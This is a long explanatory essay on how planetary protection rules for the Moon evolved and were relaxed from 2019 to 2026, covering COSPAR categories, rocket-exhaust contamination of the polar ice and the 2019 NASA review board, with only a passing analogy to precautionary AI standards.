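# The relaxation of planetary protection rules for the Moon, 2019 to 2026, and what it suggests for precautionary AI standards

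## What the rules required of Moon missions before 2019

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping spacecraft from contaminating other worlds in ways that harm science, and of protecting the Earth from material that spacecraft bring back. Specialists call the first risk forward contamination, which means carrying Earth organisms or organic material to another world. They call the second backward contamination, which means bringing harmful biological material to Earth from elsewhere, for example in a sample container or on an astronaut's suit.

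On the outbound leg of a mission, planetary protection exists so that a scientist who finds an organic molecule on another world, or something that looks like a microbe, can be reasonably sure that an earlier spacecraft did not leave it there. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) is the international scientific body that maintains the reference policy. Its planetary protection panel states that the policy does not protect the Moon or any other body for its own sake. The policy also does not cover heritage sites or space debris.

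In 1958 the International Council of Scientific Unions set up a committee on contamination because scientists feared that missions to the Moon and other bodies would spoil them for later study. COSPAR took over the work the next year, according to the policy history reprinted in *Planetary Protection for the Study of Lunar Volatiles* (2020), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. When the first committee began, no spacecraft had touched another world, so planetary protection is an anticipatory rule, meaning a safety rule adopted before anyone has observed the harm it guards against. Standards meant to prevent an AI catastrophe are also anticipatory, and the Moon shows what happened to one such rule once governments and companies wanted to go where it applied.

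### The treaty and the policy

The legal basis is the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October. Article IX requires states to study and explore the Moon and other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" (United Nations, 2002). They must also avoid adverse changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, and adopt appropriate measures "where necessary". A state that has reason to believe its planned activity could cause potentially harmful interference with the activities of others must consult them first. The treaty does not define harmful contamination, set a numerical limit for it, or name a body to decide what counts.

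Article VI makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the state. A government is therefore responsible for ensuring that a company's lunar lander complies with Article IX. Before 2019, it was unclear how the United States could meet that duty for a private mission in which NASA had no part, and the National Academies noted that several advisory reports had identified this uncertainty.

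COSPAR's policy supplies the detail that Article IX leaves out, and following it is a voluntary way of meeting the article. *Planetary Protection in the New Space Era*, a study of how the field governs itself, classes the policy as "soft law" because COSPAR is an independent organisation with no legal mandate. The version in force before 2019 was less clear that it was voluntary. It used the word "requirements" and was presented as an international standard to guide compliance with the treaty. COSPAR (2024) added the words "voluntary and non-legally binding" only in a later revision, to stop people from describing the policy as mandatory for meeting Article IX. The new wording clarified COSPAR's position without changing it, because COSPAR had never had the power to stop a launch.

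Space agencies made planetary protection rules binding. In the United States, NASA did so through *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2017), an interim directive, which is a temporary rule that binds the agency and its partners until permanent requirements replace it. The directive applied to contractors through their contracts. It also allowed NASA to supply hardware, data or money to another organization's mission only if the recipient followed planetary protection rules broadly consistent with COSPAR's. The directive did not apply to companies that wanted nothing from NASA.

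### The five categories

COSPAR sorts missions by what the target could reveal about chemical evolution and the origin of life, and by how likely contamination is to compromise later research there. The type of mission also matters, because a lander touches the surface and an orbiter normally does not. The table shows the scheme from COSPAR's March 2017 policy.

| Category | Missions | Example | What the policy demanded |
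|---|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for chemical evolution or the origin of life | Io, a moon of Jupiter | Nothing |
| II | Any mission to a body of significant interest, where the chance that contamination compromises later research is remote | Venus | Brief documentation |
| III | Flybys and orbiters, where that chance is significant | Europa, a moon of Jupiter (orbiter) | Fuller documentation, cleanroom assembly, a flight path that avoids accidental impact, possibly a reduction in microbes |
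| IV | Landers and probes, where that chance is significant | Mars (lander) | Category III measures plus microbe counts, an organic inventory and possibly partial sterilisation |
| V | Any mission that returns to Earth | Mars (restricted return) | For a restricted return, containment of unsterilised samples; for an unrestricted one, only the rules for the outbound flight |

In Category II, "remote" means that the target has no environment where Earth organisms could survive and replicate, or that they are very unlikely to reach one. Where such environments may exist, as on Mars, the rules begin to constrain the hardware. The National Academies' *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020) lists the Mars limits on bioburden, the number of living microbes on a spacecraft, which engineers usually estimate by counting bacterial spores. A Mars lander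 with no life-detection instruments could carry at most 300,000 spores on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. For a lander built to look for living organisms, the surface limit was 30 spores, either for the whole landed system or for the parts that handle the samples.

COSPAR also uses a "period of biological exploration", the time during which preserving a body's native state for the first searches for life is a driving concern. COSPAR (2026) sets this period at 50 years from launch for Mars and 1,000 years for icy worlds, where it expects missions to be much rarer. It gives no figure for the Moon.

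### How the Moon reached Category II

The Moon has been in nearly every planetary protection category. *Evolving, Enabling and Ensuring Safety of Terrestrial, Orbital and Planetary Environments* (2024), by NASA officials Seasly and Benardini, traces the changes. It assigns notional categories to the early years because COSPAR adopted the five-category scheme only in the 1980s. A NASA memo of December 1960 set out procedures for decontaminating and sterilising lunar spacecraft, which would correspond to Category IV today. In September 1963 the agency dropped full sterilisation but kept cleanroom assembly, the use of spore-killing agents "when appropriate", and covers to prevent recontamination before launch.

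When astronauts first went to the Moon, the greater fear was backward contamination, the release of alien life into the Earth's biosphere. The interagency agreement of July 1969 treated this as a possible catastrophe, and NASA put the Apollo 11 crew in a 21-day quarantine. Scientists found no life in the samples and concluded that the Moon was sterile, and from Apollo 15 onwards NASA no longer quarantined its crews. The Moon also looked too dry even for prebiotic chemistry, the reactions that precede life, as COSPAR (2021) recalled in a press release, so there was no longer a reason to worry about what spacecraft carried there. Missions to the Moon became Category I, with no requirements for the outbound trip, and lunar samples could return without restriction.

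Seasly and Benardini present this history as policy responding to scientific consensus. That description is fair for the changes after Apollo but fits 1963 less well, since NASA relaxed the sterilisation rule six years before anyone had a lunar sample to examine.

COSPAR moved the Moon back to a stricter category because of ice. From the early 2000s, evidence accumulated that water had frozen in the permanently shadowed regions near the poles, which are cold enough to trap ice and other volatile compounds. Such deposits might hold a layered record of the solar system's history, including the chemistry that comes before life, but the cold that preserves them can also trap what a spacecraft releases. In 2004 COSPAR's panel considered whether to "protect" these areas by making record-keeping mandatory. In 2008 COSPAR reclassified the Moon from Category I to Category II and added an organic inventory,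 a list of the organic materials a spacecraft carries or releases, so that later scientists can recognise contamination.

In the memo *Planetary Protection Subcommittee meeting, November 2008*, Atlas (2008) reported that NASA's advisory subcommittee also endorsed the new category, because the polar cold traps may hold a record of volatile materials laid down as the solar system evolved and NASA ought to document any human contamination of them. Atlas also noted that the requirement "imposes no operational constraints".

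The 2008 change made the rule stricter on scientific grounds, although the science was not yet secure. The National Academies describe the earlier findings as "possible evidence" of ice, which later spacecraft, including the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, confirmed. COSPAR acted on a plausible hypothesis about the ice's scientific value, before anyone had shown that a spacecraft had spoiled any of it.

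The change also rested on a different concern from the one behind the rules for Mars. According to COSPAR, no known Earth organism can replicate below −28°C, and the shadowed craters are far colder than that, so nobody expected microbes to spread there. The concern was that chemical contamination would interfere with the search for traces of ancient organic compounds. Dead bacteria interfere with that search as much as live ones, and rocket exhaust can produce misleading results even if it contains no bacteria. Sterilising a lunar lander would have done little to prevent this, but a record of the lander's materials and engine exhaust would let later investigators subtract its contribution from their measurements.

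COSPAR applied the new category to the whole Moon, although the evidence concerned the poles. Missions landing at the equator had to submit the same documents as missions landing in a polar crater. In 2021 COSPAR separated the two cases into Categories IIa and IIb.

### What Category II demanded in practice

For a robotic NASA mission, Category II meant a short series of documents. The project first asked the agency's planetary protection officer for a category. It then wrote a brief planetary protection plan, due in final form before the preliminary design review, which stated where the spacecraft would or might hit the surface. Three reports followed:

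- a pre-launch report, at least 90 days before the scheduled launch
- a post-launch report, within 60 days after launch
- an end-of-mission report, within 60 days of the formal end of the mission, with the location of any impact

A mission that wanted to run past its approved duration had to submit one more report. NASA summarized the requirements for the category as "documentation only", the same phrase its permanent rules had used in *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2011). Category I required even less. Once the officer had certified a mission as Category I, the project had no further planetary protection paperwork to submit.

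Moon missions had to provide an organic inventory in addition to the standard Category II file. The Moon was the only body in COSPAR's Category II list marked "with organic inventory", so missions to Venus or a comet did not need one. The inventory had to list every organic material whose total mass on the spacecraft exceeded 1 kg. "Organic" means roughly carbon-based, so it includes ordinary engineering materials such as paints, adhesives and composites. A complete inventory also covered organic products that the propulsion system might release and, on crewed spacecraft, those from life support. The operator had to give the kind and quantity of each major chemical constituent and a total for the minor ones.

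COSPAR also recommended that its members send it a report on their planetary protection procedures within six months of launch and, within a year of the mission's end, a report on the areas they might have contaminated. It committed to keeping these reports in a public repository and sending a record of them to the UN Secretary-General every year. COSPAR had no penalty for members that ignored these recommendations.

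Seasly and Benardini, in a slide comparing the Moon and Mars, label the Moon "easy" and Mars "not so easy". Category II set no limit on microbes or on the quantity of organic material, and the 1 kg figure was only a threshold for reporting. An operator could have landed a tonne of organic material in a permanently shadowed crater and still complied, provided that it listed the material and filed its reports. No part of the Moon was off limits. When COSPAR revised the categories in 2021, it stressed that neither the old classification nor the new one prevented any landing or closed any region.

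When the lunar rules came up for revision in 2019, the dispute was over which missions should have to document what they carried to the Moon and left there, and in how much detail. Nobody was sterilising lunar landers, and no rule had required it for decades. Documentation is a smaller burden than anything a Mars lander faces, so it is easier both to comply with and to dismiss as a formality. But a scientist who needs the list decades later may have no way to reconstruct it, while the operator can draw it up before launch from its own design files.

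NASA's 2017 directive covered robotic missions but expressly excluded human ones, as the 2011 requirements had. It was due to expire on 1 June 2019.

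## How landings can contaminate the ice at the lunar poles

A lander descending to the Moon burns hundreds of kilograms of propellant, or several tonnes if it is large. Its paints, plastics and insulation can keep releasing gas for years after touchdown. The Moon has almost no atmosphere to slow or dilute the exhaust and other gases, so their molecules fly in long arcs, land, and take off again when the Sun warms the ground. This continues until they escape to space, break apart in sunlight, or reach a permanently shadowed region, where it is so cold that they stay. These regions hold the ice that led COSPAR to tighten its lunar rules in 2008.

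### What the ice could reveal

Comets, asteroids and dust brought water and organic compounds to the young Earth and Moon, and some of those compounds may have been ingredients of the first life. Geological activity has erased Earth's record of these deliveries. On the Moon, some polar craters have been in shadow for two billion years or more. Temperatures there can fall below 50 K (−223°C), cold enough for water, ammonia and carbon dioxide to stay frozen for billions of years.

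The National Academies explained in their 2020 report on lunar volatiles that researchers could use this ice to find out which compounds reached the poles. They could also look for later reactions, since protons from space supply enough energy to build organic molecules up to a metre below the surface. The ratio of heavy to ordinary hydrogen in the ice might also help show whether comets or asteroids supplied the Earth's water.

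It is uncertain how much of the original chemistry survives. Dalla Pria, Sohier and colleagues point out that radiation may build organic molecules in polar ice, but also destroyed organic matter in several laboratory experiments. The best evidence of what the ice contains comes from LCROSS, a NASA mission that struck Cabeus crater near the south pole in 2009. The debris was about 5.6% water by weight, with smaller amounts of ammonia, methane and methanol. As of 2020, nobody had analysed the polar ice in place.

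Methane from a rocket engine is chemically the same as methane from a comet, so scientists who find it in the ice need another way to tell where it came from. Researchers have already faced this problem with the Apollo samples, which contained amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, at concentrations of up to 42.7 parts per billion. The carbon isotopes in one of these amino acids pointed to contamination from Earth as the main source. The amounts did not vary with distance from the Apollo 17 lander, so its exhaust was probably not responsible. This contamination confused the search for lunar organic chemistry, but isotope measurements let researchers recognise it decades later.

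Companies and space agencies also want to use the ice, either as drinking water or as a source of hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026) warned in *Office of Planetary Protection Update*, a briefing by NASA's planetary protection office, that organic contamination could leave impurities in water and fuel made on the Moon. They did not say at what concentration this would matter, but a mining company would still have its own reason to want a record of what earlier landers released nearby.

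### What a lander releases

In a NASA presentation, Hoey, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Organic Inventory*, compared the main sources of contamination from a landed spacecraft:

| Source | What determines the amount | How long the release lasts | How operators could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine exhaust | Propellant burned in descent, landing and ascent | Minutes to hours | Little scope, beyond the choice of propellant, engine firing and landing site |
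| Outgassing | Non-metallic material exposed to vacuum | Possibly years | Cleaner materials, baking the hardware before launch |
| Venting without a crew | Leftover propellant and waste from instruments | Seconds to minutes each time | Keeping or filtering some of the waste |
| Venting with a crew | Number of astronauts and length of stay | Possibly continuous, plus each use of the airlock | Keeping or filtering some of the waste |

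The National Academies focused on engine exhaust, which they considered the most significant source of organic contamination and the easiest to model. The amount of propellant varies greatly between landers. Blue Ghost, a small commercial lander that reached the Moon in 2025, carried about 1,000 kg at launch, while the Apollo lunar module used about 8,200 kg for its descent alone.

Very little of the exhaust is organic. Most small landers burn propellants that ignite on contact, such as monomethylhydrazine with nitrogen tetroxide. The National Academies calculated that the exhaust from this pair is 42% nitrogen, 30% carbon dioxide, 21% water and 0.06% methane by mass. An engine that burns methane with oxygen, as SpaceX's Starship does, produces mainly carbon dioxide and water, and a hydrogen engine produces almost entirely water. Larger organic molecules such as formic acid amount to a few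 parts per billion at most. These figures assume pure propellant and efficient combustion, and exclude any unburned methane that a lander might vent.

Astronauts add sources of contamination that a robotic lander lacks. Hoey and colleagues cite the Mir space station, where vents left deposits of organic material more than a micrometre thick on nearby surfaces.

### From the landing site to the cold traps

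An early model from NASA's Kennedy Space Center shows how molecules travel from a landing site to a polar crater. Shipley, Metzger and Lane (2023), in *Lunar Cold Trap Contamination by Landing Vehicles*, did the work while private teams were still preparing for the Google Lunar X Prize, a contest that ended in 2018, and they took their exhaust from the Apollo descent engine. They treated each molecule as a projectile that leaves the ground, follows part of an elliptical orbit and lands again without hitting anything on the way. Its most probable speed is

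v = √(2kT/m)

where T is the temperature of the gas, m the mass of the molecule and k Boltzmann's constant. For water vapour at 380 K, the temperature of the daytime lunar surface, this comes to about 590 metres per second, a quarter of the speed at which a molecule escapes the Moon. Almost all the water therefore falls back. Hydrogen molecules are nine times lighter, and about 31% of them escape at the same temperature.

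In a single hop at 380 K, half of the water lands within about 70 km of its starting point and 98% within about 570 km. At 1,800 K, half lands within about 400 km and nearly 8% is lost to space. A molecule that lands sticks to the ground until heat, sunlight or charged particles free it for another hop, which can happen repeatedly in sunlight. Shipley and colleagues modelled the Moon as a smooth sphere, with no crater rims or mountains in the way, and assumed that a crater floor at 40 K keeps every molecule that arrives. They concluded that landing further from a crater would reduce contamination, although the distance might have to be large.

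Parvathy Prem and colleagues simulated a 1,200 kg lander touching down near the south pole and followed the water vapour from its exhaust over many hops across the surface. According to Johns Hopkins APL (2020), the laboratory where Prem works, the vapour spread around the entire Moon within a few hours. Two months later, 30% to 40% of it was still in the thin lunar atmosphere or on the surface, and roughly 20% would freeze near the poles a few months after that. The vapour spread differently depending on whether the simulated water stuck strongly or weakly to the soil, as NASA's *Simulating Human-Made Temporary Atmospheres on the Moon* (2020) illustrates. If the model is broadly right, exhaust from past missions has already reached the polar ice, a point Scientific American's *Will Increasing Traffic to the Moon Contaminate Its Precious Ice?* also made.

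Paiva and Sinibaldi (2025), in *Can Spacecraft‐Borne Contamination Compromise Our Understanding of Lunar Ice Chemistry?*, asked the same question about methane, an organic molecule. Gohd (2026) reported on their study for Space.com in July, in *Moon landings could destroy evidence of life's origins*. Sinibaldi is the European Space Agency's planetary protection officer, and the simulated lander was the agency's Argonaut, due to first fly in 2030. The simulated descent began about 30 km above the south pole, according to an earlier Space.com article, *Moon landings could contaminate evidence about life's beginnings on Earth. Here's how*.

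The simulation ran for seven lunar days, almost seven months on Earth, and accounted for ultraviolet light and the solar wind. Methane reached the north pole in under two lunar days. By the end, 42% of it had frozen at the south pole and 12% at the north, according to *Lunar spacecraft exhaust could obscure clues to origins of life* (2026), a press release from AGU, the journal's publisher. Only a limited part of the northern share was within the latitudes that COSPAR includes in Category IIb, its class for landings at the poles and in shadowed regions. Paiva concluded that "wherever you land, you will have contamination everywhere", although a colder landing site might keep more of the exhaust nearby. Both researchers want other simulations and measurements on the Moon to check the result.

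The shares for methane (54%) and water (about 20%) are estimates of different quantities. They come from different models, and sunlight destroys some molecules faster than others.

### How much arrives, and what to compare it with

Even half of a lander's methane may be a very small amount. To estimate concentrations in the ice, the National Academies assumed that about a quarter of the exhaust from a descent can reach the ground, and that all of this spreads evenly over 17,000 square kilometres of permanently shadowed regions. This gives an upper limit on the average concentration, because some of the gas would break apart in sunlight or settle elsewhere. A crater near the landing site could still receive more than the average.

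For a one-tonne lander, this exhaust comes to 160 kg, or about nine millionths of a gram per square metre. For a 100-tonne lander built to carry astronauts, it comes to 12,800 kg, or slightly less than a thousandth of a gram per square metre. After a landing of that size, exhaust water would make up less than eight millionths of one percent of a sample taken from the top half-centimetre of soil, compared with the 5.6% water that LCROSS found. The committee expected complex organic molecules from robotic landers to be too scarce for instruments to detect.

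At the committee's figure of 0.06%, 160 kg of exhaust contains about 100 grams of methane. If half of that froze evenly across the shadowed regions, each square metre would receive about three billionths of a gram. Larger landers would leave proportionately more, and repeated landings would add to the total.

*Possible Anthropogenic Contributions to the LAMP-observed Surficial Icy Regolith* (Farrell, Prem and colleagues, 2024) compares landing exhaust with the frost that an ultraviolet instrument aboard the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter detected on the floors of the larger south polar craters. Earlier estimates had put that frost at only 2 to 60 tonnes in total. In some cases, a Starship landing could deliver more than 10 tonnes of water to the shadowed regions, possibly over 20% of the water already at the surface there. The exhaust could then mix with the natural frost and make its origin,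 which researchers have not yet determined, impossible to establish.

The National Academies' figures imply an upper limit of about 6 tonnes of water from a 100-tonne methane-fuelled lander, so the two groups largely agree on the quantity. They disagree about its importance because they compared it with different things. Six tonnes is negligible beside all the water in the top half-centimetre of polar soil, but it is a large addition to a film of frost that may weigh less than 60 tonnes. Exhaust water could also reach the frost easily. *Possible Magnetic Perturbations Associated with Starship Lunar Landings* (Farrell, Boccelli and Tucker, 2026) illustrates how molecules from a deposit of exhaust water at 89°S could get to the floors of Shackleton, Shoemaker and Haworth craters in one hop.

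The best argument that exhaust does little harm is that it stays on the surface. Many of the experts the National Academies consulted expected the most valuable prebiotic material to lie deeper, and small impacts take about 80,000 years to turn over even the top few centimetres of soil. A drill can carry surface material down much faster, and the committee thought sampling equipment might contaminate a sample more than earlier landings would. Sinibaldi wants to test whether exhaust settles on the surface and leaves the ice beneath clean. If it does, landings are a much smaller threat to scientists who drill for ancient organic compounds than to those who study the frost.

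Prem (2026), briefing the National Academies' planetary protection committee in March, summarised where recent models agree. Gas from landers may spread across the whole Moon. A single landing has a significant but probably temporary effect on the lunar atmosphere. Heavy landings near the poles may change the surface frost enough for instruments to detect the change. Prem added that all the models have uncertainties.

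### Contamination around a crewed base

Most of the contamination from gas released by a spacecraft's materials and vents falls close to the spacecraft, unlike contamination from descent exhaust. In *Venting and Outgassing Simulations of Pressurized Lunar Modules*, Boccelli, Farrell and colleagues (2026) modelled a cylindrical habitat 6 m long and 3 m wide, loosely based on an Italian design for NASA's Artemis programme of crewed Moon missions. Emptying its airlock releases about 9 kg of oxygen and nitrogen over ten minutes, and the researchers expect such releases to carry traces of organic material and bacteria too. Vents that pointed sideways sent about a thousand times more gas onto the ground than vents that pointed upwards, so pointing vents upwards could avoid most of this contamination.

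Outgassing was harder to estimate because nobody has decided what the habitat will be made of. For the insulation around the module, Boccelli and colleagues used two emission rates that differ by a factor of ten thousand. The low rate came from earlier scientific spacecraft and the high one from Peregrine, a commercial lander that failed on its way to the Moon in 2024. They expect a real habitat's rate to fall between the two.

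At the high rate, contamination could exceed the natural level of argon, one of the more common gases in the lunar atmosphere, out to about 100 metres. Water vapour is much scarcer, so even at the low rate the module's emissions would overwhelm the natural level within 120 metres. Researchers trying to detect the trace of water that escapes from polar craters might have to work at least 3 km away. At those distances, contamination falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. Astronauts can therefore get away from a base's outgassing by driving, but not from exhaust that has already spread across the Moon.

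### Whether microbes matter

The National Academies found in 2020 that lists of the biological material aboard spacecraft were "unimportant for planetary protection purposes" on the Moon. The Moon's surface has no native life, Earth organisms cannot multiply there, and natural processes would not carry them below the surface. The committee also expected that scientists could identify any biological material they found by comparing it with organisms from Earth.

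It had a further reason not to worry about robotic missions. In 2019 Schuerger and colleagues had modelled how ultraviolet light, vacuum, heat and radiation kill microbes on landed spacecraft. In the model, one lunar day reduced the number of living cells on outer surfaces by 2,479 orders of magnitude at the equator and 1,163 at latitudes above 60°, which in practice means that nothing survives. Deep inside the hardware, the reduction could be as small as 5% per lunar day. Even so, the model predicted that by 2030 every lander except China's Chang'e/Yutu would have no more than ten living cells deep inside. Chang'e/Yutu would have about 129,000.

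In August 2026, NASA (2026) announced that its scientists had found that some microbes likely to travel with astronauts could survive in shaded spots around the lunar south pole. Schuerger's figures for outer surfaces do not apply there, because a hollow that sunlight never enters gets no direct ultraviolet light and much less heat. *Microbes might get freeze-dried on the moon's south pole* (Riddle, 2026) reported the finding ahead of Artemis IV, which NASA expects to put people on the Moon for the first time in over 50 years.

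The shadowed craters are too cold for any known Earth organism to reproduce, even if its cells survive there. A freeze-dried cell can stay intact and may revive if it is later warmed and rehydrated, but it does not feed, grow or divide while frozen and dry. The NASA result therefore gives no reason to expect a few cells from a spacesuit to become a colony.

It therefore does not contradict the position NASA's planetary protection office took five months earlier. In March, Benardini and colleagues listed biological contamination of the Moon as not of concern and declared the period of biological exploration there over. Missions do not have to report how biologically clean they are, and neither astronauts nor payloads containing organisms raise a compliance problem. Benardini and colleagues reasoned that the Moon's surface cannot support life or let Earth organisms multiply, even if some cells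 survive.

The August result weakens the argument that microbes on the Moon die too quickly to matter. The National Academies had used that argument only for uncrewed missions, and they still wanted operators to report any payload that carried organisms on purpose. They also could not rule out that meteorite impacts on Earth had thrown microbes to the Moon long ago and that remnants may lie frozen in the deep ice. Comparing any remnants with Earth organisms would show that they came from Earth, but might not show whether they arrived in ancient times or with an astronaut. The committee proposed sampling the ice with sterile equipment, which would protect the remnants without limiting the microbes on every lander.

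### How strict a rule the evidence supports

This research supports treating different sources of contamination differently, but not a return to sterilising lunar spacecraft. Exhaust travels so far that a rule covering only polar landings would miss gas that reaches the polar ice from landings elsewhere. Solid materials release their gas slowly and mostly nearby, so a full list of them is more useful for a lander at the poles than for one at the equator. The National Academies noted in 2020 that COSPAR's guidance did not make this distinction. COSPAR representatives had told the committee that there might be grounds for limiting the organic inventory to gases from propulsion and life support. Hoey and colleagues also warn that materials below the reporting threshold may be significant sources of contamination, so mass alone is a poor guide to which materials belong on the list.

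A numerical limit would be much harder to justify, because nobody has established how much contamination would do harm. The National Academies called for studies of what the contaminants are, how they move and how much would spoil later research on prebiotic chemistry. They considered this information necessary even to decide whether a reporting requirement was warranted. Modelling since then has improved estimates of where exhaust goes, but the harmful level also depends on which molecules future instruments will look for, how deep they will search and how sensitive they will be. The National Academies committee held all its open meetings in September 2020 and did not have time to examine the planned instruments in detail.

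The committee also found that nobody had ranked the scientific goals for the shadowed regions. Without a ranking, there was no agreed way to decide whether the surface frost deserved as much protection as the buried ice, and the committee concluded that it could not yet identify which parts of the Moon to protect. COSPAR consulted about 130 specialists in 2020, and Scientific American reported that over 70% of respondents feared contamination could compromise the record in the ice. A majority favoured some combination of studying exhaust, listing materials and setting aside protected areas. Those answers are evidence that the people who would use the ice take the risk seriously, but a regulator could not use them to rank the scientific goals or to set a limit on the mass of contaminants.

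Given this uncertainty, the committee said the conservative approach was to keep following COSPAR's existing guidance until the first missions had studied the polar ice on site. It heard conflicting views on whether small missions could afford the required documents, and NASA's planetary protection officer told it that the agency did not organise its existing inventories for easy use in mission planning. These are good reasons to make the paperwork cheaper and more useful, but they are irrelevant to whether exhaust harms the ice.

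The order of missions also matters. The committee particularly valued the first clean samples from the shadowed regions and suggested that landers carry witness plates, which collect settling contamination for scientists to measure. Sinibaldi wants instruments on upcoming missions to test the exhaust models. If heavy landers reach the poles before anyone has taken clean samples, scientists will have to estimate the original state of the frost by subtracting the exhaust. They would have to rely on operators' records and on models that still need checking against measurements on the Moon.

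## The 2019 review board: who sat on it and what it recommended

NASA announced an outside review of its planetary protection rules on 23 April 2019, more than a year before the National Academies examined what landings might do to the lunar ice. The Planetary Protection Independent Review Board had eleven members and about three months to complete the review. Alan Stern, a planetary scientist who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, chaired the board. In October the board advised NASA to study how much of the Moon could move to Category I, which has no reporting requirements for a mission's outbound flight.

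### Who asked for a review

Two groups had called for a review board in 2018. One was the National Academies, in *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), a study that NASA had requested. Its committee expected the most disruptive changes to come from crewed missions to Mars, the return of Martian samples, and missions to moons with oceans beneath their ice. The Earth's Moon was a minor matter by comparison. The National Academies later recalled that the 2018 committee thought planetary protection involved no significant work for the vast majority of private space activity beyond documentation and a list of organic materials. Among the new private ventures, the committee saw serious concerns only in missions to Mars.

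The 2018 committee found faults in how NASA made its rules. The planetary protection office had sent requirements to projects by letter, email and word of mouth. Companies had taken little part in developing the policy, although they would have to understand and accept it. No federal agency had authority to supervise what a private mission did after launch. One of the committee's 18 recommendations was that NASA re-establish an independent advisory body on planetary protection.

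The second request came from industry. Soon after Jim Bridenstine became NASA's administrator, he created a Regulatory and Policy Committee within the NASA Advisory Council, the administrator's group of outside advisers. Mike Gold of the space technology company Maxar chaired it. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *New Committee Brings Industry Viewpoint to NAC*, its members included representatives of eleven companies, among them SpaceX, Blue Origin, Lockheed Martin and Boeing. At its first meeting, in November 2018, the committee approved a series of pre-drafted texts with little public debate. They covered subjects from export controls to astronaut endorsements, and one dealt with COSPAR's planetary protection guidelines.

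The full council took up that text in December. It told NASA that COSPAR's rules were "becoming obsolete" and did not properly account for human spaceflight and private missions. The council warned that the rules would have "a chilling effect" on both if NASA adopted them without revision. It wanted a task force from industry, science and government to write a policy that balanced protection against harmful contamination with the benefits of public and private missions. The council expected costs to become a problem but did not estimate them.

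Fiona Harrison, who chaired the National Academies' Space Studies Board, pointed out that the 2018 study had called for a similar committee, as Space.com reported in *NASA Advisory Council Recommends Review of Planetary Protection Policies*. Neither the council nor the 2018 study proposed relaxing the rules for the Moon. The council's recommendation named Mars and "other celestial bodies", and the 2018 committee had not considered whether lunar missions could go into Category I. The review board appears to have introduced that idea.

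### The charter and the timetable

Thomas Zurbuchen, who ran NASA's science directorate, chartered the board and received its advice. When he announced it, SpaceNews quoted him as saying that NASA had to revisit guidelines "put in place in a previous era". He had largely decided that the guidelines should change and was asking the board how. Under its charter, which NASA (2019) published with the final report, the board was to look at updating COSPAR's guidelines on biological contamination. Zurbuchen wanted members to consider the return of Martian samples, private robotic missions, eventual human missions to Mars, and the exploration of icy moons.

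The board's advice could also influence rules outside NASA. Foust reported in *New Committee to Review NASA Planetary Protection Policies* that COSPAR's president, Len Fisk, a former NASA official, had said he would support updating COSPAR's guidelines to follow changes at NASA. Fisk said this in December 2018, before the board had any members.

NASA estimated that the work would take each member three or four hours a week, plus travel. Between late June and late September the board held eleven conference calls and met in person four times, for ten days in all. On the first morning Gold presented the advisory council's request. Two people who had worked on the 2018 study then presented it. Later speakers came from NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the State Department, universities and several companies. The members also toured SpaceX and Lockheed Martin facilities.

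Mars and the icy moons took up much of the programme. Only one talk listed for the in-person meetings had a title that referred to a lunar venture. In it, a NASA official described the agency's experience with Moon Express, a company that planned lunar landings, and with Red Dragon, a Mars mission that SpaceX had once proposed. Members may have discussed the Moon in conference calls or during broader talks, such as one on NASA's plans for planetary science, but nothing in the published agendas suggests that they examined lunar contamination in any depth. The board acknowledged that it could evaluate planetary protection only "at a top level" in the time it had.

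The charter called for a "non-consensus" report, which allowed members to disagree in print, but none did. The board wrote that its report had "no non-consensus elements", so there is no public record of which proposals the members argued over. NASA read the report before publication to check that it was clear and within scope. According to the board, the agency did not comment on whether the recommendations were desirable or practical.

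### Who sat on the board

NASA recruited the members, and a contractor, Cornell Technical Services, vetted them.

| Member | Employer | Kind of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Stern (chair) | Southwest Research Institute | Research institute |
| Edward Bierhaus | Lockheed Martin | Company |
| Wendy Calvin | University of Nevada, Reno | University |
| Amanda Hendrix | Planetary Science Institute | Research institute |
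| Christopher House | Pennsylvania State University | University |
| Hernan Lorenzi | J. Craig Venter Institute | Research institute |
| Tommy Sanford | Commercial Spaceflight Federation | Trade association |
| Erika Wagner | Blue Origin | Company |
| Andrew Westphal | University of California, Berkeley | University |
| Charles Whetsel | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | NASA laboratory |
| Paul Wooster | SpaceX | Company |

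Four of the board's eleven members worked for companies or for the industry's trade association. Lockheed Martin, Blue Origin and SpaceX also had representatives on Gold's committee, so the three firms helped request the review and then conduct it.

Counting only industry members understates how many came from organisations that have to follow the rules. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory builds NASA's Mars rovers and must meet the microbe limits for them. Stern had led a planetary mission and had once held Zurbuchen's job at NASA. No member worked in NASA's planetary protection office, although its head, Lisa Pratt, had two and a half hours to brief the board on the second day.

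### What the board recommended for the Moon

The board produced 34 findings and 43 recommendations, each labelled "major" or "supporting". One major recommendation asked NASA to "study how much of the Moon's surface and subsurface could be designated" Category I rather than Category II. The board had no power to reclassify any part of the Moon, and it did not draw a boundary between the two zones. Space.com likewise reported in *NASA Needs to Get With the Times* that the members wanted NASA to do this work soon for both Mars and the Moon, but left the answer to the agency.

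The board's scientific reason was that researchers who study the Moon are generally not looking there for the origin of life or its building blocks, which is the interest that keeps a body out of Category I. It said that places near the poles with known ice could stay in Category II, but that most other locations, on the surface or below it, had no bearing on those questions. Its practical reason was that assigning different categories to different places could "significantly simplify and enhance exploration opportunities" for government and private missions.

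There is a good case for treating a polar crater differently from an equatorial plain, since the evidence behind COSPAR's 2008 change concerned only the poles. But the board considered only whether a landing site was itself interesting, and did not discuss whether exhaust from a landing at an uninteresting site could end up in the polar ice. Parvathy Prem's simulation of how exhaust spreads appeared only in 2020, so the board could not have used it. The board cited no research for its lunar recommendation, but it cited four papers for its view that microbes from Earth were unlikely to survive and multiply on the Martian surface.

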